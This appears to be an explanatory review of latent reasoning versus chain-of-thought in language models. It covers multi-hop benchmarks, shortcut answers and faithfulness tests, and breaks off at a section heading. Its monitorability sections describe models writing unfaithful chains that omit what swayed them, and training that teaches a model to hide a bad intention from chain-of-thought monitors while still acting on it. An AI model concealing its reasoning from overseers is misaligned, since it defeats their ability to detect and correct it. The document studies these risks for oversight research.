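# Latent reasoning on multi-hop questions: whether it can match chain-of-thought and stay auditable

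## What are latent reasoning and the trade-off it is said to involve?

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that replaces some or all of the steps a language model would otherwise write as ordinary text before its answer. Researchers call the written steps a chain-of-thought (CoT). Writing them makes models much better at problems with several parts, but a chain can run to thousands of words, and every word adds time and expense. Latent methods aim to keep the benefit while dropping most of the writing. In the common view, the trade-off is that nobody can then read how the model reached its answer.

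### How a language model produces a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its input the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. The list then goes up through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites it, using what the layer below computed for the same token and for the tokens before it. The vector of numbers that the model holds for one position at one layer is a hidden state. At the top, an output layer compares the last hidden state with every token in the vocabulary and turns the comparison into probabilities. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as

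$$\mathcal{M}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ holds the weights of the output layer, and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and goes through the stack again for the next one. Each trip through the stack is a forward pass.

The model has a fixed number of layers. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open model, for its question-answering tests. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never from a higher layer back down to a lower one. A partial result that forms at layer 25 can therefore be used only in the three remaining layers.

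Writing the result down removes that limit, because the written token goes back in at the first layer and all 28 layers can work on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from AI companies, safety institutes and universities, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that in the standard design a chain-of-thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, summarise the theoretical work as showing a gain in "effective depth", because each generated token lengthens the longest path through the network.

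However, the lowest layer of the next pass receives only the chosen token. The hidden state that produced it may also have held several tokens that were almost chosen and much other information, none of which reaches that layer. Latent reasoning is meant to avoid this loss.

### One question answered three ways

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs two or more facts, each leading to the next or compared with another. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) includes the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop goes from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second from him to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links one hop to the next. Written as functions, the question is mother(singer(Superstition)). The prompt supplies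 neither fact, so the model has to draw on parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights.

A model can answer directly, with "Lula" as its next word. If it takes both hops, it must do so within its layers, identifying the singer early enough to leave some layers for finding the mother. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this in three sizes of LLaMA-2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts. They changed the song in the prompt, say from "Thriller" to "Superstition", and checked whether the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" moved closer to the name Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases. They then artificially strengthened that internal recall and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40%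 of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. So ordinary models do some latent multi-hop reasoning, though the evidence is stronger for the first hop than the second. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but hardly any better at using that information. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of prompts.

(Earlier papers mostly used "latent reasoning" for exactly this hidden work inside the model, as Hao and colleagues note. The newer sense, and the one that matters for the trade-off, is computation that takes the place of a written chain.)

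With a chain-of-thought, the model writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula." Once the model has written the first sentence, the singer's name is part of its input, and it only has to answer a one-hop question about a named person. A reader can also see the intermediate answer, and could spot the mistake if the model had written "Michael Jackson" instead.

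With continuous thoughts, the model writes nothing in between. After the prompt, a special marker switches it into a latent mode. It computes its last hidden state as usual, skips the output layer, and takes the vector itself as the next input in place of a word. It repeats this a set number of times, a second marker ends the latent mode, and the model writes "Lula". *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the loop in two lines:

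$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e^{\text{lat}}_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e^{\text{lat}}_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $F_\theta$ is the stack of layers, and $g$ is the transformation applied to the vector before it returns to the first layer. Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, feeds the vector back unchanged. CODI, a later method, first passes it through a small trained network, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe.

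A model needs special training before it can use such inputs. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received its own final hidden states as inputs during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it produced nonsense and received no reward. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to a mismatch between hidden states and the embeddings a model normally takes as input. Coconut avoids the problem by starting with written reasoning chains and replacing the steps with vectors in stages.

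In the continuous version, the first vector may represent Stevie Wonder, either alone or along with two or three other singers, or the model may have reached "Lula" without him. We can't tell which from the output, because it is the same as for a direct answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) illustrates the formats with an arithmetic problem and gives the same sample output, "The answer is 60", for both the model without reasoning steps and the latent one.

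### Three senses of power

People who favour latent reasoning say it makes models more powerful or more efficient. That can mean the models are more accurate, need less compute to run, or can in principle solve a wider range of problems. In practice, a model can have one of these advantages without the others.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Efficiency is commonly measured by the number of tokens generated or by the time taken, and the two measures can disagree. A continuous thought takes a full forward pass, just as a written token does. Amos and colleagues instead generate thoughts with a one-layer attachment that runs much faster than the whole model, so they report time because a token count would make their method look slower than it is. Neither measure includes training, which is slow for continuous thoughts because the passes have to run one after another.

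In their timings, skipping the reasoning altogether made the model 5.59 times faster than writing out a chain on grade-school mathematics, but only about twice as fast on two-hop questions, where the chain is just a sentence or so long. A latent method that adds steps of its own would have an even smaller speedup on two-hop questions.

In the same experiments, a gain in speed came with a loss of accuracy. One of the methods Amos and colleagues tested, iCoT, gradually removes the written steps from training until the model answers without them. On two-hop questions about facts the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already knew, iCoT ran 1.80 times as fast as a written chain but scored 36.3%, compared with 43.1% for the written chain. On questions whose facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, iCoT was still faster but scored only 28.8%, compared with 54.8% for the written chain and 33.5% for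 a model trained on questions and answers alone.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues for latent reasoning in terms of bandwidth. A token carries about 15 bits, roughly what it takes to pick one item from a vocabulary of 33,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much. This is a maximum capacity, and it doesn't measure how much information a trained model stores there or can retrieve. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite several proofs that latent models are in principle more capable than models that write out their steps, for instance at finding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The intuition is that a vector can hold many candidate paths at once, while a written step has to name one. But these proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Whether it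 does is an empirical question, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe regard as unanswered for current models in general.

### The claim

The trade-off claim, stated exactly, is that removing the requirement that intermediate steps be words buys power, and that the price is inspection.

Hao and colleagues argue for the gain by observing that most tokens in a written chain are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the human language network stays largely inactive during reasoning. The fluency argument is stronger, because how the brain separates language from reasoning is weak evidence about a network trained almost entirely on text.

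Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read chains-of-thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, and they warn that models reasoning in continuous vectors would lose this safety advantage. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes the current choice as "a stark trade-off" between black boxes such as Coconut and systems that attach a separate decoder to explain the vectors afterwards.

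The claimed trade-off could be wrong about either the gain or the loss. Reasoning without words might not improve accuracy. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) say in *Thinking Without Words* that methods based on continuous vectors still lag behind written chains, and Ferreira and colleagues also mention a remaining gap. Both groups work on latent methods and have no obvious reason to understate their performance.

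Latent reasoning might sacrifice less auditability than it seems to. Ferreira and colleagues planted hints in mathematics and commonsense questions and tried to detect when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had relied on one. Their success depended more on the task and their level of access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. However, their most reliable detector was a probe trained on the hidden states, which is very different from a person reading written reasoning. Written chains are also an imperfect standard of comparison, since a trace supports an audit only to the extent that it is readable, complete and used by the model to reach its answer.

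The trade-off claim often appears with a weaker one, that shorter traces take less compute. The weaker claim is true but has little to do with vectors. A model could write "Singer: Stevie Wonder. Mother: Lula." and save half the tokens while still reasoning in English. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists many methods that shorten traces by skipping uninformative tokens, asking for concise steps or stopping once the model is confident. If a latent method uses fewer tokens than a full chain, that supports only the weaker claim. To support the trade-off claim, the method would have to beat a written trace that uses similar compute, or solve something that the written trace can't.

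### The kinds of method

Five kinds of method bear on the question, and they differ in what becomes of "Stevie Wonder" on the way to "Lula".

- Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut and CODI, put vectors in place of the written steps, so that the name never appears.
- Thoughts in words produced while the question is read, as in the Thinking States method of Amos and colleagues, let the model note "Stevie Wonder" as soon as it has read far enough to infer him, and fold the note into the tokens that follow.
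- Mixed traces combine words and vectors, either by keeping the delicate steps in writing and compressing the rest, as Xie and colleagues do, or by blending a word's embedding with hidden-state information at each step, as in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*.
- Invented tokens, as in the Abstract Chain-of-Thought of Ramji and colleagues, give the model a reserved vocabulary of symbols with no prior meaning, and it learns to write a short string of them instead of sentences.
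- Latent thoughts with a trained translator keep the vectors but add training that teaches a separate decoder, or in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* the same model, to turn them back into readable steps.

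## What do multi-hop benchmarks test, and can they be passed without the hops?

Researchers compare reasoning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Many questions in the standard multi-hop benchmarks can be answered by an easier route than the intended hops. A latent method writes out no steps whether it reasons through the hops or takes the easier route. A correct answer to a two-hop question therefore doesn't show that the model made both hops.

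### The benchmarks

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA*, each meant to need two Wikipedia paragraphs. About three-quarters of the paragraph pairs come from linked articles, so the subject of the second article can serve as the bridge entity. For example, to answer "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", the reader first has to find that the player was Buddy Hield. The remaining pairs lead to comparisons, such as whether two rock bands had the same number of members. When the researchers classified 100 questions by hand, 42 had the chain form of the Hield question, 27 were comparisons, 15 asked for something that met several conditions, and six needed only one paragraph.

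A HotpotQA score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting, because the same question can test different abilities. In the "distractor" setting, the model receives ten paragraphs, two that it needs and eight similar ones. In the "full wiki" setting, it has to retrieve the right paragraphs from more than five million, and the 2018 baseline model's F1 dropped from 59.0 to 34.4. Researchers can also give the model only the question, which tests its parametric knowledge.

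*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions were made by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of being written by crowd workers. It has 192,606 questions, each with ten paragraphs. The largest group, 86,979 questions, chains two facts ("Why did the founder of Versus die?"). Another 57,989 compare two things directly, and 40,160 do both, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" The last 7,478 are about relations such as "grandfather", which the model has to work out from two simpler ones. The answer to 31.2% of all the questions is yes or no, and random guessing between the two would get about half of those right.

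*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is smaller and harder. It joins single-hop questions from five older datasets wherever the answer to one appears in the wording of another. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. To identify the city, the reader has to go from a style of furnishing to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother, Maria Theresa, and then to Vienna, where Maria Theresa died.

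The usual scores are exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, and F1, which gives credit for shared words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. F1 penalizes small differences in wording less than EM does, but it can also give a high score to a model that stops halfway. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. The right answer is "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", and the bridge entity is his son, "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". A model that takes only the first hop and answers with the son matches five words out of six, so it scores 0.83 on F1 and zero on EM.

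Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions, written by hand and kept only if a search engine answered them wrongly. The questions come without supporting paragraphs, so the model has to remember the facts or search for them. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a lead of three or four points doesn't show that one method is better than another.

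PrOntoQA and ProsQA require several steps but no knowledge of the world. A PrOntoQA problem lists rules about invented categories, such as "every wumpus is a tumpus", and asks whether a statement follows from them. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for their work on Coconut, has branching rules, so the model has to find which of two candidate categories it can reach. Because the categories in both sets are invented, a model can't answer from remembered facts. But success shows only that a model can follow links given in its prompt, not that it can recall an intermediate answer, such as Stevie Wonder, and use it to find his mother, Lula.

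### Right answers without the hops

A shortcut is a statistical cue that gives the right answer without the intended hops. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The intended hops are from that book to Kurt Vonnegut, then to his best-known novel. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can ignore *Armageddon in Retrospect*, look for the words "satirical novel" and copy the title next to them.

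Questions asked without supporting paragraphs have shortcuts too. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, consider a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model may reach that answer without using 1984, because her name and "United States" often occur together in its training text or because "United States" is a common completion after "the country of". By their count, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

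Trivedi and colleagues use a simple probability model to show why this matters more as questions get longer. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability $p$, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability $r$. If the hops are independent, a model that does all $k$ of them succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, while a model that skips to the last hop succeeds with probability up to $r$ for any $k$. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, the model that does every hop succeeds more often on two-hop questions, 64% to 50%, but less often on four-hop questions, 41% to 50%.

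This can ruin a comparison between latent reasoning and chain-of-thought. A model that skips the hops gets a respectable score quickly and without writing intermediate steps, so its results look like those of a good latent reasoner. If its score is close to that of written chain-of-thought, it is easy to mistake this for evidence that the model reasoned in its vectors, when it may have done no reasoning at all.

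Trivedi and colleagues tested how well models can score using shortcuts alone by training them on incomplete input, which made the intended reasoning impossible. They used small reading models of the time, each trained on about 20,000 questions. The table compares the models' F1 scores with human scores.

| Benchmark | One paragraph only | All paragraphs, no question | Question, no paragraphs | Humans |
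|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 84.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model scored 50.1 without being given the question. Some of that must come from the large share of yes/no answers, and some from the templates, which make it fairly easy to guess what a set of paragraphs is there to support. Ho and colleagues had already tried to make the test questions hard by running a single-hop model over the whole collection, moving the questions it solved into the training data, and drawing the test questions from the rest. As a result, a single-hop model can solve about 92% of the training questions. This is a problem for latent methods, which generally need training, because training on this set does little to make a model learn the second hop.

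MuSiQue is harder to pass without the hops because it filters out questions that allow shortcuts. It blanked out the bridge entity in each second question, such as the name in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", and kept the question only if a trained model could no longer find the answer among ten paragraphs. Just 26.5% of second questions passed. MuSiQue also prevented the training and test sets from sharing any single-hop question, answer or paragraph. With a random split instead, the score of the model that saw no question rose from 3.4 to 69.5.

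MuSiQue still has shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues also tested a system that breaks the question into parts and answers them one by one. It scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, much like the decline that $p^k$ predicts. A model that answered in one go scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. Its flat scores are hard to explain if it was doing every hop, though they don't prove that it was skipping any.

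### Deleting a fact to see whether the answer survives

Those reading models are five years old, and current models know far more. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on the same three benchmarks in a more direct way. They took the questions a model had answered correctly, deleted one of the facts it was supposed to need, and asked again. Their measure is the behavioural necessity rate, the share of such deletions after which the model no longer finds the answer:

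$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i}(1 - D_{ih})$$

$I^+$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly with the full text, $H_i$ is the set of facts needed to answer question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers correctly after fact $h$ is removed. If every hop were necessary, the rate would be close to 100%.

Averaged over the three models, the failure rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, then, the model could do without a fact that the benchmark's makers had marked as essential in about five cases out of six. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed accuracy, so the failures came from losing the particular fact.

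Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions, replacing real people and places with invented ones and adding complete rival chains to the text. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript that is now in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote one that is now in West Museum. To answer a question about the son's manuscript, the model has to use the family relation to pick the right museum. On the rebuilt questions the rate rose to 94.4%, while the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% correctly, so they can do the hops when nothing else works.

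A breakdown on 73 of these questions suggests where the shortcuts come from. Rewriting the needed facts with invented names raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%. Adding one kind of rival chain raised it to about 86%, and adding two kinds raised it to 91.3%. The first increase suggests that the models had been answering many of the original questions from memory, even though they were given the paragraphs. But the rewriting also split some facts into several pieces, which may account for part of that increase.

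The necessity rate describes what a model's answers depend on, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish whether the model used a given hop internally. They also didn't test the models that supply most of the evidence on latent reasoning, which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models remember fewer facts, so memory probably helps them less. They could still exploit shortcuts in the paragraphs, as even smaller reading models did in 2021.

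### Composing remembered facts without writing

When the model has to remember both facts, researchers can check each hop separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of examples where the model gets both single hops right and the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues had reported the gap in the GPT-3 models in 2022, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms it in newer ones, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on tasks such as going from a book to its author's year of birth. Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a related measure, latent composability, which is the share of combined questions a model gets right among those where it knows both single hops. Writing $A_1$ and $A_2$ for correct answers to the single hops and $A_{12}$ for a correct answer to the combination,

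$$\text{gap} = P(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \neg A_{12}), \qquad \text{composability} = P(A_{12} \mid A_1 \wedge A_2)$$

Composability is a better guide to reasoning than the gap. A model that knows both facts for 10% of the questions but never combines them has a gap of only 10%, even though its composability is zero.

The "Superstition" experiments of Yang and colleagues did not screen out shortcuts. Several of the same researchers later built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop prompts meant to leave as few shortcuts as possible. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every prompt whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of them. In scoring, they also excluded prompts that a model might answer without being given the starting entity.

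In a test of 41 models, the results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models reached a composability of about 80%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year a person was born, the figure was about 5%. With a written chain-of-thought, the models did much better and their results varied less between types. Larger models did clearly better than smaller ones with a chain, but only slightly better without one.

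The 80% figure is the best available evidence that ordinary models can do real latent two-hop reasoning over remembered facts, but it rests on only 166 of the 7,232 prompts, those with a country as the bridge. Another 6,975 prompts, or 96%, have a year as the bridge. The set is this uneven because, for some types of prompt, the starting entity and the answer often appear in the same document, and the filter removed most of those prompts. An average over the whole set is therefore close to the score for years alone, and a set with the proportions reversed would make the same models look like excellent latent reasoners. The country result held up when the researchers extended the search for joint appearances to the whole web through Google.

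Yang, Kassner and colleagues also found that a recognisable internal representation of the bridge entity forms more often for the types of prompt that models answer well. This fits the idea that models succeed on country prompts by taking the first hop. It is less clear why year prompts are so much harder. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that composition gets harder for relations of this kind, but the proof covers only single-layer networks.

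Researchers can control the facts more tightly by inventing them and training a model a little further on them (fine-tuning), so that no web page can link the first name to the answer. After such fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o fail to combine two invented facts without writing out a step, but they can combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. A failure on two invented facts is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason latently. The failure may result from the fine-tuning, which can leave a model less able to use what it has learned.

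Newer models still do better with written steps. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, wrote 967 four-hop questions with a reference answer for every step, and 10 trained reviewers spent about 300 hours checking them. Each question has at least one hop that involves arithmetic. In one example, the model has to work out that seven candidates can form 35 committees of three, subtract 35 from 1968, and name the Irish party founded in 1933. With four answer options, GPT-5.4 scored 49.2% when it answered directly and 70.8% with a chain-of-thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 55.4% to 73.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 44.9% to 72.6%. Because the questions include arithmetic, these differences don't measure only the ability to combine facts.

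Gu and colleagues use the step answers to separate missing knowledge from failed composition. When the models knew all four steps, their direct answers were right only about 60% of the time, and writing a chain raised accuracy by 21.9 points. When they got three of the four steps wrong, writing a chain did not raise accuracy. A written chain evidently helps a model combine facts it knows but can't supply missing ones, and there is no obvious reason a latent chain should be different.

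Gu and colleagues also report that the last step fails most often, and read this as a bottleneck in combining several facts. Their figures only partly support that reading. When the models answered directly and had to rely on their own earlier answers, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time. Supplying the correct earlier answers lowered the error rate by only 4.7 points, so most of the errors come from the difficulty of the fourth question itself.

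### Conditions for a fair test

A multi-hop question tests whether a model can combine facts only if the model knows those facts. When the model must answer from memory, the test should ask about each hop separately and score the combined question only if the model gets both hops right. Otherwise, a latent method can lose to a written chain because its training damaged the model's recall, or win because its training added facts.

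The most useful control, which is also easy to run, is to train the same model on the same questions and answers with no intermediate steps and compare its score with the latent version's. Both versions can use the benchmark's shortcuts, so only the difference between their scores can be credited to the latent steps. The iCoT model of Amos and colleagues fails this check on facts from its fine-tuning data, where it scored below the model trained on answers alone. Even a higher score wouldn't show that the latent steps perform the intended hops, because the extra vectors may only give the model more computation.

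When the text supplies the facts, a tester should delete them one at a time and also delete irrelevant text for comparison, as in REALHOP. When the model recalls the facts from memory, the nearest equivalent is the SOCRATES filter. Invented facts are a good addition but shouldn't be the only test, because ordinary models often fail on them for reasons that may have little to do with reasoning.

Results also need to be reported separately for each question type and number of hops. A gain only on yes/no comparisons gives little evidence of how a model handles bridge entities, and an average over SOCRATES would almost completely hide the country result.

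The answer format can matter as much as the method. On the multiple-choice version of Omanic, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 25.7%, about chance, to 53.6%. When the model had to write the answer, exact match rose only from 9.3% to 11.0%, so much of what it learned may have been how to choose between options. Writing a chain of thought raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice score by 18 points but lowered its exact match by six points.

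All these checks also apply to written chain-of-thought, because a model can write "The author is Kurt Vonnegut" and still take its answer from the only paragraph that mentions a satirical novel.

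## When is a reasoning trace auditable, and does chain-of-thought qualify?

To be auditable, a reasoning trace must be readable, used and complete. It is readable if a person can understand it, used if changing it changes the answer accordingly, and complete if no steps that decide the answer happen outside it. Readability is not enough, because a sentence such as "The author is Kurt Vonnegut" can be clear and true but still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A trace can meet each condition to a different degree, and doing well on one is weak evidence that it does well on the others.

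### The tests on one question

One example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the reasoning chain "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula."

We can test whether the chain is readable by showing it to someone who has never heard the song and asking for the bridge entity. Anyone who reads English will say Stevie Wonder. Real chains can fall between plain English and gibberish, so *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would rate the chains after being calibrated against human ratings.

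A reasoning trace is easier to follow than to judge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of software-security problems, together with another model's reasoning, its final answer and the reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. On the output of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models they tested, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people judging the DeepSeek analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so the analyses could be judged, but only by a competent reader. Two-hop questions are easier to judge because anyone can look up the facts involved, such as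 who sang "Superstition".

We can test whether the model uses the chain by changing "Stevie Wonder" to "Michael Jackson" in the first sentence, deleting everything after that sentence, and having the model continue. If the model uses what it has written, it will answer "Katherine", the name of Jackson's mother. Without the deletion, it could copy "Lula" from the second sentence. The new answer also has to match the swap. If the model answered "Diana", the edit would have affected the answer, but the model would not be using the name in the way a reader would assume.

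Suppose the model still answers "Lula" after the swap. The original chain then fails the test, even though it reads perfectly. The model may have found Lula within its layers before writing anything, then produced the two sentences as a justification. Or it may have silently corrected the mistake, since Jackson didn't sing "Superstition". Asking the same model for an immediate answer helps to separate these explanations. If it can't find Lula without writing, silent correction becomes more likely.

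Removing the chain is also the basic test of completeness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* puts three dots in place of the whole chain and scores each answer separately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses prompts that contain a planted hint, but the score works for any prompt:

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{corr}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

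Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer with the chain and $\hat{y}_{\text{corr}}$ the answer with the dots. If the model still answers "Lula" with the dots, it can reach the answer in a way the chain doesn't show, though this doesn't prove that it did so when the chain was there. If it no longer answers "Lula", the chain was needed, but something else may also have influenced the original answer, such as a user's remark that the mother is probably called Lula.

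Checking whether a chain is complete therefore requires further tests. A tester can plant a hint, confirm that it changes the model's answers, and check whether the chain mentions it. A tester can also reword the chain without changing its meaning. If the original wording carried hidden information, the model's accuracy should drop. No single test catches every kind of unfaithful chain, so Davies and Bearman recommend a suite of them.

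### Whether the property lasts

A model's chain of thought may be auditable now but become less so with more training. If developers reward only the final answer, "Lula", the model has no incentive to keep the intermediate step, "Stevie Wonder", in plain English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way drifted from legible English, and they warn that penalising length might lead a model to skip important steps. If developers instead reward chains for how they look, the model may learn to write "Stevie Wonder" whether or not it uses that step to reach the answer. More worryingly, penalising particular content in a chain can teach a model to hide a bad intention and still act on it.

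Some pressure on the chain is accidental, because the same weights write both the chain and the final answer, so training the model to give agreeable answers can change its chains too. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising reasoning, because it might also make models reason more safely. But a model that passes a faithfulness test before later training can't be assumed to pass afterward, and Davies and Bearman want developers to report scores from both before and after. The same caution applies to latent methods, which generally retrain the model and often reward it for short traces or correct answers.

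### What experiments on written chains have found

In an early experiment with planted cues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models sometimes gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, then edited the chains of thought directly. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none a standard multi-hop benchmark, and collected 100 chains per question, with an average length of four sentences.

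In one experiment, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue, which is close to the Stevie Wonder swap. In one case, the mistake changed the final answer. The model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, and because 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

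The table gives results for six of the eight sets. The first two columns run from 0 to 1 and show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Questions | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
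| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On algebra, having the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the three easiest science sets it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model was mostly writing out reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. The LogiQA row shows that accuracy is a poor guide to use. Its chains raised accuracy by only one point, yet they affected more answers than the chains for any other set except algebra. (The figures for added mistakes are probably a little low, because the model that wrote the mistakes produced a plausible one only about 80% of the time or slightly more.)

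Lanham and colleagues also found that strings of dots as long as the chains did not improve accuracy, which counts against hidden computation in that model. Reworded chains worked about as well as the originals, which counts against a hidden code. More worryingly, they found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful chains on most of the tasks.

The small models common in latent-reasoning research seem to depend heavily on their written chains. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama to write chains for PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the logic problems with invented categories, and then removed steps. The models needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning tokens to reach their usual answers, while latent models needed almost none of theirs. The chains mattered even when the task could be done without them. On PrOntoQA, a Llama trained to answer directly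 scored 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for the one that wrote chains. A model trained to write a chain before answering apparently comes to depend on it. Part of the effect may come from the interruption itself, since stopping a chain halfway creates a situation that didn't occur in training.

Chen and colleagues used planted hints again in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and reported that models trained to reason at length can also leave the deciding factor out of their chains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint, and applies the three-dots test to chains that the hint test had marked as unfaithful. The two sides partly measure different things. If a user suggests "Lula" and the model then works through Stevie Wonder without mentioning the suggestion, the answer may well depend on the written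 steps even though they are incomplete. Such a chain would be adequate for checking the facts, but not for checking whether users can sway the model.

### Why an incomplete chain can still help

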